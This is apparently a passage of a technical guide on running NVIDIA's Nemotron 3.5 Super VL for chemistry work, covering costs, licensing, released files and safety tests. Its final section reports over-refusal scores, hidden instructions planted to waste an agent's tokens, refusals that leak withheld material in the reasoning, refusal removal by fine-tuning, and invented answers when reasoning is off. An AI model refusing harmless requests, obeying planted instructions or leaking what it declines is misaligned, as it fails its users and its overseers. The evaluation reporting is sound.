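Higher figures for the DGX Spark may be for Lightning rather than Super VL. For example, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Reports Nemotron Speed Gains With DSpark on DGX Spark* (2026) reports up to 126.9 tokens a second for Lightning on a 64-gigabyte Spark, which has too little memory for Super VL's 75-gigabyte file.

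### What further training needs

Adjusting all the parameters takes far more memory than running the model. With the common Adam optimizer, each parameter typically needs 2 bytes for its value, 2 for the direction of the next correction, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages:

124.5 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 2,000 gigabytes.

That would fill 25 H100s even without the training data, so a laboratory would need at least four eight-GPU servers.

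NVIDIA also supports low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is a correction:

W′ = W + BA.

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, LoRA trains two thin matrices of width 16, which together contain about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This removes most of the memory needed for gradients and the optimizer's running averages, but the frozen model still takes up 249 gigabytes in BF16. Training therefore needs at least four H100s, and more for long examples.

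Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate many answers. If it writes 16 answers to each of 1,000 questions, at 14,400 tokens per answer, it has to produce 230 million tokens. A DGX Spark generating 20 tokens a second would take 133 days. One GB200 would take about 13 hours at the speed NVIDIA measured with many agents running simultaneously. A Spark is useful for testing the questions and the scoring program, but the training should run on a cluster.

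### Hosted prices

Many laboratories will find it easier to pay a hosting company per token. *Nemotron 3.5 Super VL API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the comparison site ModelIndex, lists five hosts as of 17 October, two days after the release. Prices are in dollars per million tokens:

| Host | Input | Output | Repeated input | Context limit (tokens) | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 262,000 | BF16 |
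| DeepInfra | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 262,000 | 4-bit |
| CoreWeave | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1,050,000 | NVFP4 |
| Together | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 262,000 | Not listed |
| Venice | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 262,000 | 4-bit |

Only CoreWeave offers the full million-token context window. The other hosts' limit is enough for 13 papers of 20,000 tokens each, or about 78 page images at the earlier Omni model's highest resolution.

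Crusoe and DeepInfra charge the same price for different numerical formats, so laboratories can cheaply test whether rounding changes the model's answers. A chemist could send the same 200 spectra to both and compare the results, as long as the data aren't confidential.

For agents, the price of repeated input can matter more than the price of new input. Suppose an agent sends the same 100,000 tokens of papers at each of 20 turns. If the host recognises the repeated text every time, the input costs about 16 cents at Crusoe and 5 cents at CoreWeave, even though CoreWeave charges 50% more for new input.

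### The cost of reading a thousand papers

If N papers each have a input tokens and b output tokens, and the prices per million tokens are P for input and Q for output, the total cost is

N × (aP + bQ) / 1,000,000.

The cheapest hosts charge $2.40 to process 1,000 papers of 20,000 tokens each with 1,000-token answers, of which $2.00 is for input and $0.40 for output. If the model also writes 15,000 tokens of reasoning for each paper, the output costs $6.40 and the total rises to $8.40. Hosts charge for reasoning as output, so the length of the reasoning affects the bill more than the length of the papers.

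These figures assume that the model receives extracted text. If it received page images at Omni's highest resolution, each paper would take about 73,000 tokens, and the input would cost $7.30 instead of $2.00. With short answers, the total would triple to $7.70, which is still less than a cent per paper.

The cost of running agents is less predictable, because a few runs may never stop. In NVIDIA's Terminal-Bench runs, roughly 4.5% of attempts did not finish and produced about 700,000 tokens each. At the cheapest hosts, the output of such an attempt costs 28 cents, compared with less than 3 cents for a typical finished one. A limit on output tokens prevents most of this waste.

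Buying a DGX Spark to save on these prices makes little sense. The better reason to buy one is to keep data in the laboratory. NVIDIA launched it at $3,999 in October 2025, which would cover the $8.40 job more than 470 times. The Spark would take about 12 years to run that many jobs, one paper at a time.

Closed models cost more. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At those prices and with the same token counts, processing the thousand papers would cost $52 with short answers and $232 with long reasoning, more than 20 times as much as with Super VL. Gemini 3 Pro is no longer Google's newest model, and a different model might use more or fewer tokens for reasoning.

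With long reasoning, the closed model costs about 22 cents more per paper. If each mistake takes $10 of a chemist's time to find and correct, the closed model is cheaper overall once it makes 23 fewer mistakes in the thousand papers.

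## Licence, released files and safeguards against misuse

NVIDIA's licence for the Nemotron 3.5 models is permissive, so a laboratory can probably use Super VL, change it and build products on it without paying or asking permission. NVIDIA has also published much of what went into the model, but not enough to rebuild it exactly or to repeat all its vision scores. The company cannot take the model back or see how people use it. The most detailed safety results are for smaller related models.

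### What the licence allows

NVIDIA's August overview lists OpenMDW-1.1 as the licence for Nemotron 3 Ultra and "all Nemotron 3.5 models". The Lightning model card (NVIDIA, 2026) lists the same licence. Super VL came out two months after the overview, so a company should still read the licence file released with the weights before building a product.

OpenMDW stands for "Open Model, Data and Weights". The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, introduced it in 2025 because ordinary software licences don't clearly cover a model's parameters. Version 1.0 has these terms:

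| Activity | Terms in OpenMDW-1.0 |
|---|---|
| Research and commercial use | Free, with no list of forbidden uses |
| Modified versions | Allowed, with no duty to publish them |
| Passing on the model or part of it | Include the licence and the notices of origin |
| Using the model's outputs | No restrictions or obligations |
| Suing someone over patents in the model | Ends the user's rights, unless the other side sued first |

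Version 1.1 is numbered as a minor revision, so these terms probably still apply. If they do, a drug company could train the model on its own chemical reaction data and keep the trained model secret. If it gave the trained model to a partner, it would have to include the licence and NVIDIA's notices. It could also use Super VL's answers to train another model.

Closed models have stricter terms. Anthropic restricts the use of Claude's output to build competing models, so a laboratory that uses Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a teacher model, as NVIDIA suggests, should check whether the terms permit its project.

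NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Super under its own licence. When the model launched in March, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that the licence allowed commercial use but had "safeguard" clauses that standard open-source licences lack. Super VL started from the older model's parameters, but NVIDIA owns both models and can license the new one differently. It has not changed the licence on existing copies of the older model, so a laboratory that runs both has two sets of terms to follow.

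NVIDIA also offers Super VL as a NIM, a container that combines the model with tested serving software. NVIDIA applies a separate software licence to the predecessor's container and probably does the same for Super VL's. A group that wants only the OpenMDW terms can download the weights and run them with vLLM.

### What can be downloaded

According to NVIDIA's October announcement, *Open From Data Center to Desktop*, the model is available through Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenRouter and NIM. Users can download models and data from Hugging Face and ModelScope, while OpenRouter passes requests to hosting companies.

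| Item | Where | What to know |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model, BF16 | Hugging Face | The version to train further |
| Post-trained model, NVFP4 | Hugging Face | The smaller version for running |
| Base model, BF16 | Hugging Face | Trained on text alone, despite "VL" in its name |
| LiLiCorr drafter | Hugging Face | Optional, for faster answers |
| Training datasets | Hugging Face | Cover only part of the training |
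| LitmusBench v0.2 | Hugging Face | A dataset, with its own licence to check |
| NeMo Gym and NeMo RL | GitHub | Include settings for many of the published tests |
| Drug-metabolism recipe | A server in NVIDIA's own domain | May not be open to outsiders |

NVIDIA calls LitmusBench "open source" in its November post, but that description does not itself license the dataset. A dataset's terms can differ from those of the model it was made for, so a company that wants to train a commercial model on LitmusBench should read the terms on the dataset's page.

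The drug-metabolism recipe is the least certain item because the post links to an employee's project on gitlab-master, a server name NVIDIA uses for internal code. The links for NeMo Gym and NeMo RL go to GitHub. A laboratory that can't open the project can still follow the post's steps with these two public libraries, but it would have to write the questions and scoring program itself.

### What NVIDIA has kept back

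By August, NVIDIA had published more than 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data, about 50 million post-training examples and about 2 million reinforcement-learning tasks for the whole Nemotron family. Super VL was trained on about 26 trillion tokens, but training can use the same text several times, so these figures don't show exactly how much of its training data is unpublished. When NVIDIA introduced the Nemotron 3 family in 2025, it promised only the data it has the right to redistribute.

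Some of the missing data concern vision. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes training the specialist for image tools, such as cropping and counting, on "a curated mixture of internal data". The list of released checkpoints doesn't include that specialist or the ones for images, video and reasoning. Researchers therefore can't compare these specialists directly to find out which of them taught the model to read charts.

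The vision scores are also harder to repeat than the text scores. NVIDIA ran its tests in NeMo Gym and published the settings, but its open tools do not yet include eight of the image and video benchmarks: CharXiv, MMLongBench-Doc, OCR-Reasoning, OCRBench v2, MathVision, BabyVision, V* and Video-MME-v2. These eight account for nine of the 11 multimodal scores in NVIDIA's comparison. NVIDIA ran them with either the benchmark's official software or internal programs that it plans to publish. An outside group can run the same benchmarks, but small differences in how it resizes images or extracts answers could change the results.

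The main exception among the text-based science tests is Humanity's Last Exam with tools, which NVIDIA ran in a separate internal system. NVIDIA also has yet to release the program that searches training data for leaked test questions.

### Open weights or open source

Open source traditionally means more than open weights, because a programmer with the source code can see how a program works and rebuild it. A model's parameters are closer to a finished program than to its source code, since they don't show which articles the model learned chemistry from or why it confuses two structures.

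The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires developers to release the parameters, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't have to publish all the data, but they must describe what they leave out.

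Super VL clearly meets the first requirement and largely meets the others. Its weak point is the description of the internal data. For the image-tool specialist, NVIDIA gives only a few sentences on the types of question and how it filtered them. NVIDIA calls the family "open-weight" in its overview, and the most accurate short description of this release is "open weights with much of the training data".

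Few laboratories could rebuild the model even with all the data. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token:

6 × 12.7 billion × 26 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

A GPU that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 63 years. The published data are more useful for smaller tasks, such as checking whether a test question appeared in the training data.

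### What a permanent copy is worth to a laboratory

A laboratory that keeps the weights on its own disks can decide when to change models. Doubleword's page *Nemotron-3-Super-120B* reports that the hosting company retired the predecessor on 30 October 2026, less than eight months after the model's release, and recommended a 30-billion-parameter model instead. A group halfway through using Doubleword to extract melting points from 5,000 papers would have had to find another host or finish with a model that makes different mistakes, unless it could run the downloaded weights itself.

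A permanent copy also lets other researchers check published work, because a chemist can name the exact file in a paper and a reader can run the same model years later. NVIDIA lists the predecessor's files with dates and digital signatures, which let users confirm that nobody has altered the files. NVIDIA updates the NIM container every two weeks, so its users should record the container's version too.

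The same file doesn't guarantee the same answer. The model normally samples its tokens at random. Even without sampling, different GPUs or numbers of users can change the order of additions, and the tiny rounding differences sometimes tip the choice between two nearly equal tokens. If this happened at only one token in 10,000, the chance that a 14,400-token answer came out identical would be

0.9999¹⁴⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 24%.

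Most such differences only change the wording. A study should therefore repeat each question several times and report how often the extracted value changes. It should also record the size and cropping of any images.

### What NVIDIA can no longer control

NVIDIA can publish a better version of Super VL, but it can't replace the copies that people have already downloaded. A company that runs a closed model can fix a dangerous flaw for all its users at once, block an account or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* sets out 16 unsolved technical problems in this area. Anyone can modify an open-weight model or run it without oversight, and nobody can undo its spread. One benefit, according to the paper, is that outside researchers can test such a model more freely.

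A drug company can run the model locally so that no outsider sees its questions, but someone who intends harm can do the same. Hosting companies can monitor their own customers, but not people who run local copies.

The OpenMDW-1.0 licence doesn't fill this gap because it has no list of forbidden uses. Someone planning a crime would be unlikely to obey such a list anyway. Laws on weapons, drugs and privacy apply whatever the licence allows.

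Testing before release matters more for an open model because the developer has fewer chances to fix problems later. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026 against four criteria designed for their particular risks. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none. The review shows that the usual standard is low, but it ended before Super VL's release and so doesn't show how well NVIDIA tested this model.

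### Safety training and the tests of chemical misuse

NVIDIA trained Super VL to decline some dangerous requests. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes safety data that is mostly the same as Nemotron 3 Ultra's, with additions on demographic bias and "dual-risk CBRNE content". CBRNE covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, and "dual-risk" presumably refers to knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses, such as toxicology. The paper's main comparison with other models includes no safety benchmark, so it doesn't show how well this training worked.

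NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* describes a general procedure for assessing risks. In it, NVIDIA wrote that it was not developing frontier models but could apply its existing framework to emerging capabilities. The document contains no test results for Super VL.

Scale AI, which supplies training data and customises models for companies and governments, describes Model Risk Bench in its announcement *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (1 December 2026). NVIDIA and partners released this open collection of tests alongside guidance that NVIDIA wrote with Microsoft on the risks of using open models in business. The collection groups the risks into categories and provides tests to measure them. Scale wrote new tests for the risks that had no public one.

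Scale also used its own benchmark, *FORTRESS* (2025), which measures how models respond to requests that threaten national security or public safety. One of its three subject areas covers chemical, biological and other CBRNE hazards. Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything. For example, a model should summarise news reports about an accident at a chemical plant but decline to explain how to cause one.

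Scale Labs' *FORTRESS* page gives two scores out of 100, and lower is better for both. The risk score measures harmful content in the answers, and the over-refusal score measures how often a model declines harmless requests. The table puts results for four models from the original study beside those that Scale reported for Lightning:

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
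| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, as released | 25.8 | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, after Scale's training | 15.3 | – |

The training reduced Lightning's risk score by about 40%. The announcement doesn't give the matching over-refusal scores, which a chemistry group would need. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of the four older models but declined about one in five harmless requests, which could frustrate a toxicology laboratory.

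Scale reports only that Super VL gives fewer harmful responses than comparable open models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. The benchmark, FORTRESS, covers chemical misuse among other risks, but the announcement has no separate chemistry score for Super VL. FORTRESS uses written requests, so the model might respond differently to a drawing or a photographed page. The risk score measures what a model will write and doesn't test whether the chemistry would work.

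Two of Scale's other results are for Bolt, which NVIDIA made by compressing and retraining Super VL. Bolt may therefore behave differently from Super VL. The released version of Bolt declined 8% of requests to sort job candidates by characteristics such as religion or age. After further training, it declined 59% and still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions. Its resistance to hidden instructions that waste tokens rose from 47% to 93%. An agent that reads web pages and papers could encounter such instructions, so a laboratory should test Super VL for the same weakness.

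In a test closer to everyday scientific work, Lightning identified 86% of the questions that lacked a necessary fact when reasoning was on, but only 37% when it was off. If Super VL behaves similarly, a chemist who turns reasoning off to save money and asks for a reaction yield without giving the starting amount might receive an invented number.

Scale has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the training that produced them. It also wrote the benchmark, and its own testers built much of the training data, so the improvement could be smaller on another organisation's test. Scale reports that each round of training took little computing power. This helps laboratories that want a safer model, but someone else could probably remove the refusals with just as little computing power.

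Ordinary scientific training can also weaken the safeguards. NVIDIA advises teams to test a model for unsafe outputs and resistance to manipulation, and to look for changes in behaviour after customising it. Scale's results don't cover a model trained further on chemistry. A laboratory that follows the drug-metabolism recipe should run the same safety tests before and after training, including harmless questions its chemists need to ask about hazardous substances.

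Safety checks need to cover a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. The cloud company Ubicloud compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models, including Nemotron 3 Ultra, and found Claude safer. In some cases a model refused in its visible answer, but its reasoning contained the material it was supposed to withhold. Anyone who runs Super VL locally can display its reasoning, so a shared university service should hide the reasoning or filter it as well.

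NVIDIA offers a separate filter, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a 4-billion-parameter model that checks text and images against 24 categories of risk. It could help a university stop misuse of a shared server, including harmful requests sent as images. But anyone running a private copy of Super VL can leave the filter out.
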